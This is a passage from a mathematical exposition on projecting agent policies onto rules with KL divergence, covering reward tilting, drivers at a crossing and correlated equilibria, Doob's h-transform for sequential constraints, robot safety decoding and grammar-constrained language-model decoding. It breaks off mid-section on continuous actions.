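E_p[r] − βD(p‖π).

The number β > 0 sets the penalty for changing the policy, in units of reward per nat of KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes maximizing reward minus this penalty as the problem underlying several methods for training language models on human preferences, where the penalty helps preserve the original model's general abilities.

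Maximising this quantity over a compliant set C is itself a projection. Define a reward-tilted policy

ρ(a) = π(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π(b) exp( r(b)/β ).

This is exponential tilting with −r(a) as the cost and 1/β as λ, so the identity behind the cost-limit formula gives, for any policy p with finite divergence from π,

E_p[r] − βD(p‖π) = β log Z − βD(p‖ρ).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy, so the compliant policy that maximises the left side is the one closest to ρ. The designer can find it by tilting π towards reward, which gives ρ, and then projecting ρ onto C. For a ban, the projection deletes the forbidden actions from ρ and renormalises. For a cost limit, the projected policy is proportional to π(a) exp( r(a)/β − λc(a) ).

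Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the identity for unconstrained policies, using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The identity holds for each policy p, so it remains true when only some policies comply with the constraint. Dymetman also traces how control theorists, reinforcement-learning researchers and language-model developers arrived at the exponential solution largely independently. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and ρ as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the derivation line by line for whole sequences of events.

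With the park closed, the price β determines where the robot's policy lies between the closest and the best. Figures are rounded.

| β | Cycle path | Pavement | Road | Average reward | KL divergence from π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4.30 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 4.66 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 5.57 | 1.22 |
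| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 5.93 | 1.72 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 1.90 |

Plain projection is the case in which the penalty for changing the policy is so large that the rewards have no effect on the result. With the cost limit of 1.5 in place of the ban, setting β = 2 raises the average reward from 4.79 to 6.02, and 16% of deliveries still go through the park.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that, without a constraint, a policy p falls short of the optimum by exactly βD(p‖ρ). Under a ban, the Pythagorean identity gives the same formula with ρ replaced by its projection.

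#### Base policies that already reflect the rewards

Projection and optimisation also agree, with no extra tilt, if the base policy came from KL-regularised training. Suppose training started from a policy π₀ and produced π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β ). Then π already serves as ρ, and projecting it gives the compliant policy that maximises E_p[r] − βD(p‖π₀), which is the same policy that training under the rule from the start would have produced.

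For example, a robot trained in this way from the uniform policy with β = 2 would send 84% of its deliveries through the park, 11% along the pavement, 4% along the cycle path and 1% along the road. If the park closes, renormalisation raises the pavement's share to 69%, and the robot's expected reward is 5.21. Because the base policy gave higher-reward routes more probability, most deliveries go by the best remaining route.

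In practice, training only approximates the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rewards reached by two widely used training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with the highest reward possible at each divergence, on one task about safe answers and another about summaries. Both algorithms stayed well below that maximum. Best-of-N, a simple method that draws N answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it.

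The robot can use the same method after a ban. If it draws two routes from the projected policy and takes the one with the higher reward, its average reward is 4.99 and its divergence from the projected policy is 0.14 nats. No policy at that divergence has an average reward above about 5.00.

### Wrong rewards, a zero price and future consequences

Optimising improves on projection only if the rewards are right. With correct rewards and no constraint, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain from tilting is exactly

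E_ρ[r] − E_π[r] = β( D(ρ‖π) + D(π‖ρ) ).

This follows from averaging log( ρ(a)/π(a) ) = r(a)/β − log Z under ρ and under π, then subtracting the second average from the first. After the ban, the renormalised policy replaces π. At β = 2 the formula gives 2 × (0.181 + 0.213) = 0.79, the difference between 5.09 and 4.30 in the table.

Suppose the designer's records list the road at 8 points when it really earns 1. Tilting by these rewards sends more deliveries down the road as β falls. The true average reward is 4.18 at β = 5, 3.73 at β = 2 and 2.56 at β = 1, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. Plain projection earns more than any of these, at 4.30. Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse this problem in general and relate the loss from a wrong reward to the size of the error and to 1/β, so a smaller β magnifies the effect of mistakes. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging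 n reward models brings the result closer to the ideal, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share.

The coefficient β must also be above zero, because the formula for ρ divides by it. As β approaches zero under a ban, the policy in the limit chooses only the highest-reward permissible actions that π takes, and it splits any tie in proportion to their probabilities under π. If the cycle path also had a reward of 6, it would receive two thirds of the deliveries and the pavement one third. Maximising reward directly would not determine how to split the tie. It could also choose the ferry, which π never uses and which neither KL-regularised choice nor projection would ever choose.

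The rewards in this section are for a single decision. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* that an action can be safe and highly rewarded in itself but still leave the agent no safe way to finish its task. The next section covers rewards and rules that extend over time.

### Two drivers at a crossing

Projection is harder to carry out when a rule concerns what several agents do together. For example, suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. Each independently goes or waits with probability 1/2, so each of the four joint outcomes has probability 1/4. A rule bans the outcome in which both go.

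If we treat the pair as one agent that chooses a joint action, projection works as before. We delete the banned outcome and renormalise, which gives each of the other three outcomes probability 1/3: the first driver goes alone, the second goes alone, or both wait. The divergence is −log 0.75, or 0.288 nats.

The drivers cannot follow this policy by themselves. Under it, each driver goes a third of the time, but if they chose independently, both would go one time in nine. They need a coordinating signal, such as a device that draws one of the three outcomes and tells each driver what to do.

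Without a signal, a policy is compliant if the drivers choose independently and never both go. If each went with some positive probability, both would sometimes go, so one driver must always wait. Because the drivers choose independently, the joint divergence is the sum of their individual divergences. The driver who always waits contributes log 2, or 0.693 nats, and the other can keep the base policy and contribute zero. Either driver can be the one who waits, so there are two solutions, equally close to the base policy.

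The tie is possible because independent policies do not form a convex set. Mixing the two solutions requires a shared signal, such as a coin flip that both drivers can see. If the coin decides which driver must wait while the other chooses freely, the divergence is 0.347 nats. Even this crude signal removes most of the difference between 0.693 and 0.288 nats.

Many rules about several agents need no signal. If two robots have a limit on the sum of their average costs, the tilting factor for a pair of routes is exp( −λc(a₁) − λc(a₂) ), which splits into one factor for each robot. Each robot can therefore tilt its own policy with the same λ and choose independently. A signal matters when the rule depends on the combination of actions.

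### Whether the drivers would follow the projection

So far the drivers have done as they were told. Suppose instead that each cares about a payoff. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a crossing in which a driver gets 0 for waiting, 1 for going alone and −1 for going when the other driver also goes. This game has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes with probability 1/2, so the base policies used here are already stable without the rule. Each driver gets an average of 0 under the base policies and 1/3 under the joint projection, because the projection removes the collisions.

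A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In 1974, Robert Aumann extended the idea to correlated equilibrium, in which a device draws a joint action and recommends to each player their own part of it, and no player can gain by disobeying.

The joint projection passes this test. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to go or wait. Going would then give −1 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 0, which is no better than waiting.

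That second driver is exactly indifferent, so a small change can break the equilibrium. If each base policy instead gave going a probability of 0.4, a driver told to wait would face another who goes with probability 0.4, and disobeying would yield an average payoff of 0.2. The divergence does not depend on payoffs, so projection does not guarantee an equilibrium.

A designer can add obedience as a further constraint. For the first driver it requires

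p(both wait) − p(only the second goes) ≤ 0,

which has the form of a cost limit, with a cost of 1 for the first outcome, −1 for the second and τ = 0. The second driver has a matching condition. Projecting the policies with probability 0.4 onto the ban and both conditions again gives 1/3 to each outcome, at a divergence of 0.193 nats. The ban alone would cost 0.174, so in this case obedience costs very little. *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022) selects equilibria by a similar criterion, minimising the KL divergence from a chosen joint policy that gives every joint action positive probability.

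The drivers can also do better than the projection. A traffic light that always lets exactly one of them go, each half the time, gives each driver an expected payoff of 1/2. Disobeying a red light then always causes a collision, so neither driver is indifferent about obeying. The KL divergence of this policy from the base policies is 0.693 nats. KL-regularised choice gives policies between the projection and this traffic light. If the reward is the sum of both drivers' payoffs and β = 1, each outcome in which one driver goes has probability 0.42, and both drivers wait with probability 0.16. A driver told to wait still strictly prefers to obey.

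The independent solutions are not Nash equilibria. When the first driver always waits, the second earns 1/2 by going half the time but would earn 1 by always going. That change would still comply with the rule, since the first driver never goes.

### Optimising within a shared rule

Game theorists usually treat shared rules differently. Each player maximises their own payoff, and the rule limits which policies they may choose given what the others do. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a compliant combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing their own policy while keeping the combination compliant.

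Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that such equilibria exist for a broad class of games in which each player's constraints may depend on everyone's strategy. *A note on coupled constraint Nash games* (2022) describes the main case, in which all players share one compliant set that is convex and compact. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) applies shared rules of this kind to a reinsurance model, where regulatory norms restrict several agents.

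That existence result does not apply to the drivers' independent policies, which do not form a convex set, but we can find the equilibria by hand. If one driver ever goes, the other must always wait, and the first then does best by always going. This gives two generalised Nash equilibria, which in this game are also ordinary Nash equilibria. In each, the driver who goes gets a payoff of 1 and the one who waits gets 0, and the policies are 1.386 nats from the base policies. Each equilibrium gives the same total payoff as the traffic light, but one driver receives all of it.

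A constrained correlated equilibrium combines signals with shared rules. As Boufous and colleagues define it, no player can gain by departing from the recommendations in a way that keeps the joint behaviour within the rule. They prove that every correlated equilibrium that satisfies the constraints is also a constrained one, but that some constrained equilibria are not correlated equilibria. In the example of the drivers who go with probability 0.4, a driver told to wait under the ban alone would gain by going, but would sometimes cause a collision. The definition excludes that departure, so the joint projection counts as a constrained correlated equilibrium. This is reassuring only if something prevents drivers from breaking the rule. Boufous and colleagues do not model enforcement, but they mention agreements, self-restraint and regulation as possible answers.

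#### Choosing among many equilibria

Shared constraints often produce a range of equilibria. Suppose two robots have the base policy and costs from the running example, and the city requires their average costs to add up to at most 4. Each robot's only objective is to stay as close as possible to its own base policy. If the first keeps its average of 2.75, the second has to come down to 1.25. Neither can then move closer to its base policy without breaking the limit, so this is a generalised Nash equilibrium. The reverse arrangement and every split in between are also equilibria.

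Rosen's remedy was the normalised equilibrium, which fixes the ratios between the players' multipliers for the shared constraint (*On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria*, 2022). In the simplest version, all the multipliers are equal. *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports that this version has become so standard that many papers do not mention the assumption. The equal-multiplier version is convenient to compute but excludes the other equilibria. *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (2025) shows that when all the players share one constraint set, every normalised equilibrium is a generalised Nash equilibrium, but the converse does not hold in general.

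For the two robots, the normalised equilibrium with equal multipliers is the joint KL projection, because both minimise the sum of the two divergences under the same limit. Each robot has λ = 0.40 and an average cost of 2. The total divergence is 0.30 nats, compared with 0.62 when the second robot makes the whole adjustment.

With equal multipliers, a nat of change counts the same for both robots. If the second robot carries medicines and the city wants to count changes to that robot's policy double, the first robot's multiplier should be twice the second's, so that the first robot tilts twice as strongly. The city has to choose this ratio, because neither the base policies nor the limit determines how to divide the required change between the robots.

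## Rules that apply over a sequence of decisions

Many rules apply to a whole sequence of decisions. Suppose the robot leaves its depot by the east or west gate, with probability 1/2 each. Both gates are permissible, but a rule forbids certain complete trips. Under the base policy, 10% of trips from the east gate comply, and 90% of trips from the west gate do.

Stepwise projection corrects each decision separately. The first choice breaks no rule, so its probabilities stay at (0.5, 0.5). After the gate, the robot removes the forbidden continuations and renormalises, which gives a divergence of log 10 in the east and log(1/0.9) in the west. The average divergence is 0.5 × 2.303 + 0.5 × 0.105 = 1.204 nats.

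Whole-sequence projection treats each complete trip as a single action. The compliant trips have a total base probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Trips from the east gate make up 0.05 of that 0.5 and trips from the west gate make up 0.45, so the projected policy chooses the east gate with probability 0.1 and the west gate with probability 0.9.

The divergence of a run is the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over the situations that the new policy reaches. Changing the first choice adds 0.368 nats but lowers the later decisions' contribution from 1.204 to 0.325 nats, because the robot now rarely reaches situations where most continuations are forbidden.

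Resampling can produce either policy, depending on how much of the trip the robot redraws after planning a complete trip and finding it forbidden. Starting again from the depot gives the whole-sequence projection, while keeping the chosen gate and redrawing only the rest of the trip gives the stepwise projection.

A designer may sometimes prefer a policy with a larger divergence. If the two gates serve different customers, whole-sequence projection cuts the eastern customers' share of trips from half to a tenth, although no rule forbids serving them. The designer can prevent this by fixing each gate's share of trips and projecting the trips from each gate separately, which in this example gives the stepwise policy.

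### Weighting actions by the chance of staying compliant

The robot doesn't need to list every trip to find the whole-sequence projection. Let h(s) be the probability that the base policy, starting in situation s, finishes the run without breaking the rule. At the end of a compliant run h is 1, and once the robot has broken the rule it is 0. Suppose for now that each action a leads from s to one definite next situation s′. Then

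h(s) = Σ π(a|s) h(s′),

so a program can calculate h by working backwards from the end. The projected policy is

p*(a|s) = π(a|s) h(s′) / h(s).

Multiplying the probabilities along a compliant run confirms this. Each h(s′) in a numerator cancels the h(s) in the next denominator. Since h is 1 at the end, the result is the run's base probability divided by h at the start, which is the base probability renormalised over compliant runs. This reweighting is called Doob's h-transform.

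Suppose the robot makes two deliveries a day and their total cost must never exceed 5. The situation has to include the cost so far, because that cost determines which routes are still permissible.

| First route | Base probability | h after this route | Product | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.22 |
| Cycle path | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.33 |
| Pavement | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.33 |
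| Road | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.45, so the divergence is −log 0.45, or 0.80 nats. Stepwise projection would leave the choice of first route unchanged, so it would send half the first deliveries through the park and then have to use the pavement or the road on those days. Its divergence is 1.01 nats.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that the two methods agree at a decision exactly when h is the same after every permitted action. Otherwise, the divergence of the whole-sequence choice from the stepwise one is the average of log(h(s′)/h̄) under the whole-sequence policy, where h̄ is the average of h under the stepwise policy. For the two gates, this is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5), or 0.368 nats.

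### Dead ends

Stepwise projection can lead the robot into a situation with no permitted action, even though every earlier step was permitted. Suppose the daily limit is still 5 and the city closes the pavement and the road every afternoon. A robot that takes the park in the morning has used 4 of the 5. In the afternoon, the only open routes would add 4 and 2, and either would take the total past 5, so renormalisation would have to divide by zero.

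A program can find dead ends by working backwards. It marks a situation as dead if no action is permitted there, or if every permitted action leads to a dead situation, and then bans actions that lead to dead situations. Here the ban removes the park from the morning's options, and stepwise projection gives the other routes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Removing the dead ends still doesn't account for how likely the base policy is to stay within the limit in the afternoon. If the robot takes the cycle path in the morning, it must take it again in the afternoon, which the base policy does with probability 0.3. If it takes the pavement or the road, both afternoon routes are within the limit, and the base policy takes one of them with probability 0.8. The h-transform therefore gives the morning cycle path, pavement and road probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Its total divergence is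 1.39 nats, compared with 1.50 for stepwise projection with the dead ends removed.

### When the outcome also depends on chance

The h-transform gives the wrong answer when the result of an action is partly random. Suppose a robot's base policy takes a risky action with probability 0.8 and a careful one with probability 0.2. The risky action leads to a rule violation half the time, and the careful one never does.

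The robot takes the risky action and complies with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and it takes the careful action and complies with probability 0.2. Conditioning on compliance gives the risky action a probability of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. A robot that acts on these probabilities breaks the rule one third of the time, which is only slightly better than the base policy's 40%.

The error comes from conditioning on compliance, which changes the probabilities of chance outcomes as well as the robot's choices. The risky action always turns out well in compliant runs, but the robot can't control the outcome. The correct projection changes only the robot's choices and keeps the outcome probabilities fixed. The only compliant policy is then to take the careful action every time, at a divergence of log 5, or 1.609 nats.

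To derive the general rule, let V(s) be the smallest divergence the agent can have over the rest of the run, starting from s, while obeying the rule. V is 0 at the end of a compliant run and infinite after a violation. Nature's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the logarithm of the ratio, leaving only the divergences of the agent's own decisions. In situation s the agent therefore chooses p to minimise

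Σ p(a) ( log( p(a)/π(a|s) ) + E[V(s′)] ),

where E[V(s′)] is the average over nature's responses to a. This is exponential tilting with E[V(s′)] as the cost and λ = 1. The solution is proportional to π(a|s) exp(−E[V(s′)]), and the minimum is minus the logarithm of its normalising sum:

V(s) = −log Σ π(a|s) exp( −E[V(s′)] ).

E[V(s′)] is infinite for the risky action, so that action has zero weight. The careful action has a weight of 0.2, so V is −log 0.2, as above. If each action leads to only one possible next state, V(s) = −log h(s) and the recursion for V becomes the one for h.

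When an action's outcome is random, averaging V and then taking exp(−V) gives a different weight from averaging exp(−V) directly. Suppose an action leads to one of two situations with equal probability, and exp(−V) is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Averaging V first gives the correct weight, the geometric mean of 0.3, while averaging exp(−V) directly gives 0.5. A second action that always leads to a situation where exp(−V) is 0.4 should have more weight than the first, but the direct average would give it less.

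If every action carries some risk, no policy has a zero probability of violation, and V is infinite from the start. The designer has to limit that probability instead. In the example, a limit of 10% gives the risky action a probability of 0.2 and the careful one 0.8. The divergence is 0.83 nats, about half that of the absolute ban. The same recursion calculates this policy if V after a violation is a finite number λ, which a program adjusts until the probability of violation is 10%.

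### KL-cost control

Control theorists derived nearly the same recursion from a different problem. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov considered a system that moves between states at random when left alone. A controller can change the transition probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old. In a later paper, Todorov writes the total cost of a step as this divergence plus a cost q(s) for being in state s, and calls the uncontrolled behaviour the passive dynamics.

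The smallest total cost v then satisfies v(s) = q(s) − log Σ P₀(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)), where P₀ is the passive dynamics. Writing z = exp(−v) gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ P₀(s′|s) z(s′),

which is linear in z, so standard methods for linear equations can solve it. If q is zero in permitted states and infinite in forbidden ones, z is h and the optimal controller is the h-transform. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, extended the theory to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence.

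Todorov's model lets the controller choose any probabilities for the next state, including for the parts that depend on chance. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, object to this with the example of a car climbing a hill in wind and rain. They write that the control action in Todorov's solution "would modify the weather". Letting the controller choose chance outcomes is the same mistake as conditioning on the risky action turning out well.

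They solve this by splitting the state into a part the agent controls and a part nature controls, and fixing nature's transition probabilities. The KL cost then involves only the agent's part. They prove that the best policy averages the future value over nature's next move, multiplies each base probability by the exponential of that average, and renormalises. If V is minus the future value, this is the recursion above. Their model assumes that the agent's current action doesn't affect nature's next move, although the outcome can depend on both. The derivation of V doesn't need this assumption.

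The averages inside the exponential make the equation nonlinear, so the linear method no longer works. Bušić and Meyn instead introduce a weight on the reward. They start with a weight of zero, where the base policy is optimal, and follow a differential equation that describes how the solution changes as the weight increases. For a path-finding problem with more than 1,000 states, they computed the policies for their whole range of weights in less than an hour on a standard laptop.

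### A budget for each step or for the whole run

A limit on average cost can apply to each decision or to the run as a whole. Suppose the robot makes one delivery in the morning and one at night, when there are fewer pedestrians and each route has a quarter of its morning cost. The base policy's average cost is then 2.75 in the morning and 0.69 at night. If the city limits the average cost of each delivery to 1.5, the night delivery already complies, and the morning one requires λ = 0.70, which gives a divergence of 0.42 nats.

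If the city instead limits the average total for the day to 3, both deliveries share one multiplier, as the northern and southern deliveries did under a single limit. With λ = 0.22, the morning average is 2.34 and the night average is 0.66. The divergence is only 0.05 nats, because the part of the limit not used at night is available for the morning delivery.

When earlier choices affect later situations, the cost enters the recursion at every step:

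V(s) = −log Σ π(a|s) exp( −λc(s,a) − E[V(s′)] ).

Here V includes λ times the future cost as well as the future divergence. The same λ applies in every situation, and a program can search for the value that makes the expected total cost meet the budget. Bušić and Meyn's method suits this search because its weight is λ when the reward is minus the cost.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) uses a recursion of this form to learn social norms and other constraints from demonstrations. Its policies maximise reward plus entropy, with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward at each step. The entropy term corresponds to a uniform base policy. The paper also points out that an older principle, which maximises the entropy of whole runs, is valid only when the environment has no randomness. It fails in random environments for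 the same reason as the h-transform.

With a budget for the expected total, the policy doesn't depend on how much of the budget has already been used. A robot that used a lot in the morning follows the same policy at night as one that used little, because λ and the future costs are the same for both. If the total must never exceed the budget, the situation has to include the remaining budget, as in the example with two deliveries and a limit of 5. This rule is stricter, and it multiplies the number of situations the program has to consider.

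### Feasible-future decoding for robots

Nguyen and colleagues' paper of October 2026 applies whole-sequence weighting to robots controlled by vision-language-action policies. Such a policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and assigns a probability to each possible movement. The policy stays fixed, and a separate program, the decoder, sometimes replaces the action the policy samples.

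Nguyen and colleagues define a target distribution over the runs that the policy and the environment could produce. It keeps only the runs that complete the task within a safety budget, and tilts them towards high reward and low cost. They derive that the probability of the next action under this distribution is proportional to the product of the action's base probability, an exponential factor for immediate reward and cost, and what they call the feasible-future mass. Without the tilt, this mass is the probability that the robot completes the task safely after the action if it continues with the same policy. This is the same quantity as h, with task success included in the rule.

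An example with four actions, whose base probabilities are 16/27, 8/27, 2/27 and 1/27, illustrates the factors. The first action is immediately unsafe. The second is safe but leads to a dead end, meaning that the policy cannot finish the task safely from there, although a different controller might. The third leads to safe completion a quarter of the time, and the fourth always does. If only immediately unsafe actions are excluded, the second action is the most probable of those left. If dead ends are excluded too, the third is. Multiplying each base probability by the chance of safe completion and normalizing gives the third action probability 1/3 and the fourth 2/3.

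The target has the flaw described above, because it conditions random outcomes in the environment as well as the robot's choices. In the example with a risky and a careful action, it gives the risky action a weight of two thirds. The ideal decoder in the paper takes the action with the highest weight, so it would choose the risky action every time and break the rule half the time, more often than the base policy does. Nguyen and colleagues present the target as a reference distribution and don't claim that it solves the control problem.

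#### The decoder

Calculating the feasible-future mass at run time would usually take too long, so the main decoder, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. It keeps the policy's sampled action unless that action repeats one that just failed or caused a collision, would end the task too early, or is explicitly prohibited. In those cases, it compares the sampled action with the 12 most probable ones, after excluding those that fail safety and task checks or are far less probable than the top action.

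The score is the logarithm of the base probability, plus a term for immediate risk, plus 0.1 times a term for the future. The future term is a fixed formula that slightly favours turning and moving forward and penalises actions the robot has repeated in its last five steps. It doesn't estimate the probability of safe completion. If an action that leads to a dead end passes the initial check, the decoder can't avoid it, because it never compares that action with the alternatives.

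Nguyen and colleagues tested the decoder in simulated homes on three tasks: picking up, finding, and fetching an object. For each task, they used one policy trained for performance and another trained for safety, and ran 160 to 200 episodes per setting. They compared VICS-G with the unmodified policy and with RCD, a decoder that always chooses by base probability and immediate risk.

| Task and training | Success: policy | Success: RCD | Success: VICS-G | Cost: policy | Cost: RCD | Cost: VICS-G |
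|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, performance | 89.4% | 77.5% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety | 92.5% | 85.0% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Find, performance | 78.0% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 0.93 | 3.39 |
| Find, safety | 85.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Fetch, performance | 48.8% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 2.97 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety | 57.0% | 36.6% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 1.74 | 3.01 |

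VICS-G lowered the average safety cost in every setting, by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. RCD lowered the cost much further, but partly because its episodes often ended before the robot had finished the task. In one episode, the unmodified policy kept retrying a blocked forward move on its way to an apple and failed with a safety cost of 23. RCD stopped early with a cost of 3, while VICS-G turned, backed away and reached the apple with a cost of 11.

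#### How much the future term contributes

These results provide little evidence about the theory, because most of the improvement may come from detecting repeated failures. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by setting the weight of the future term to zero and leaving the rest of the decoder unchanged. Restoring the term lowered the average cost in four of the six settings, but every 95% interval for the change in cost or violations included zero. In the "find, performance" setting, where the full decoder had its largest reduction, the term raised the average cost by 0.91 and lowered success by 3 percentage points. They also tuned the decoder on about 10% of the episodes and included those episodes in the results.

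Another version, VICS-R, follows the theory more closely. At one early decision, it simulates four continuations for each of up to three actions and takes the action that most often leads to completion at zero cost. VICS-R completed 30.2% of 172 fetching tasks at zero cost, compared with 27.9% for VICS-G. This difference of four tasks is not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

Four continuations are very few. Nguyen and colleagues prove how many are enough to identify the best action with a given confidence. If there are three actions, each viable one has at least a 50% chance of safe completion, and the best has twice the weight of the next, their formula gives 379 continuations per action for 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the number given by the formula increases with the inverse square of the lowest probability of safe completion, so tasks in which the robot rarely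 finishes safely need the most simulation.

### Grammar-constrained text generation

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The text so far is the situation, and the model's probabilities for the next token are the base policy. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the only randomness is in the choice of token, and the h-transform is the correct projection.

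A grammar can define which complete outputs are valid, such as working program code or JSON data. The usual method applies the grammar one token at a time. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a program called a parser determines which tokens the grammar allows next, and the model chooses among them. The parser allows a token only if some valid text can follow it. This prevents the model from reaching a point where it can't complete a valid output, but it doesn't account for how probable the valid text is.

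*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified the resulting bias and defined the task of sampling from the whole-sequence projection instead. In the paper's example, a model has to write a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and does so about 90% of the time when unconstrained. A grammar then restricts it to 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. The model gives 0 and 1 about the same probability as the first digit, so with masking it starts with 0 about half the time. The grammar then forces it to write 00000, which it would otherwise write about twice in ten billion attempts. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

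The bias appears even when a model gives even odds to each digit. All 17 of these strings are then equally likely and should each have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and every other string 1/32. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) also uses an example with 17 equally likely strings. It attributes the distortion to masking not accounting for whether a token will lead to a valid sequence, and proposes a lightweight correction.

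#### Learning h from earlier samples

Park and colleagues call h the expected future grammaticality and estimate it with an algorithm called ASAp. ASAp first sets h to 1 for every prefix the grammar allows, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. After each output, it works backwards through the text and subtracts the probability of the tokens that the grammar excluded. After it generates 00000 once, for instance, its estimate of h for a first 0 drops to almost zero. The estimates never fall below the true h, and they converge to it as the number of samples grows.

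ASAp can converge slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems in program writing and sentence parsing, using Mistral-7B. On both kinds of program problem, ASAp came much closer to the target averages than masking did, but on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the algorithm impractical for this reason. An early version of *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can exclude each kind of error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with text length. In the published version, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) accept some distortion to reduce computation.

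A closer match to the model's distribution helps only if the model is good at the task. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs out of 2,000, while masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp had converged slowly, it produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363.

A program can also correct masked samples afterwards by weighting them. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step, so the product of these totals over the text is the weight that cancels the distortion. In the example with two gates, an eastern trip has a weight of 0.1 and a western one 0.9. The program can draw many masked texts and then choose one with probability proportional to its weight. Sequential Monte Carlo methods do this while the texts are still incomplete, dropping those with low weights and copying those with high ones.

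#### Results from 2026

Nie and colleagues prove that calculating h exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the class that covers most programming-language syntax. The calculation is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of puzzles, and no efficient method is known for that counting. The result holds even for a model that gives each token the same probability wherever it appears.

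One test of this bias used strings of 16 brackets that had to balance, with at most three levels of nesting. For Qwen3-8B, the total variation distance between masking and the whole-sequence projection was 0.996, where 1 means no overlap. This is an extreme case, because without a mask the model would write a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

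In a separate comparison on the bracket strings, masking had a distance of 0.418. Looking one token ahead lowered it to 0.359, and calculating h exactly lowered it to 0.014. Exact calculation also removed the bias for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid outputs, while looking one token ahead made the bias worse for some of them. Approximations are least reliable where h is small. If the average h is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the estimates can shift the next-token probabilities by up to 0.11 in total variation distance. If the average is one in ten million, the estimates have to be accurate to within a small fraction of that.

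Nie and colleagues also examined speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens and a larger one check them. The check reproduces the larger model's distribution exactly, so if that distribution is masked, it also reproduces the bias from masking.

In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) change the base policy instead of correcting it at each use. They train the model on valid outputs, rewarding those to which the original model assigns high probability and from which it can reconstruct the input. They calculate this probability without the mask, because renormalising at every step can give an improbable text a high probability. On three tasks with models of one to eight billion parameters, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the originals when both chose the most probable allowed token at each step.

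On two of the three tasks, the trained models also matched or beat beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and takes longer. On the same two tasks, they matched or beat Sequential Monte Carlo and a related sampling method, even though these generated ten times as much text. The scores measure how useful the outputs are, not how close they are to the whole-sequence projection of the original model. The training moves probability towards valid and informative outputs, so by design it departs from the original proportions that the projection would preserve.

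## Continuous actions and learned policies

Many actions are quantities, such as a speed or a steering angle. Suppose the robot chooses how far to drive to the right of a path's centre line, in metres, with negative numbers meaning left. Its base policy is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new norm requires the robot to stay at least 1 metre to the right of the line.

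A continuous policy has a density, and the probability of any interval is the area under the density over that interval. The KL divergence takes the same form as before, with an integral in place of the sum:

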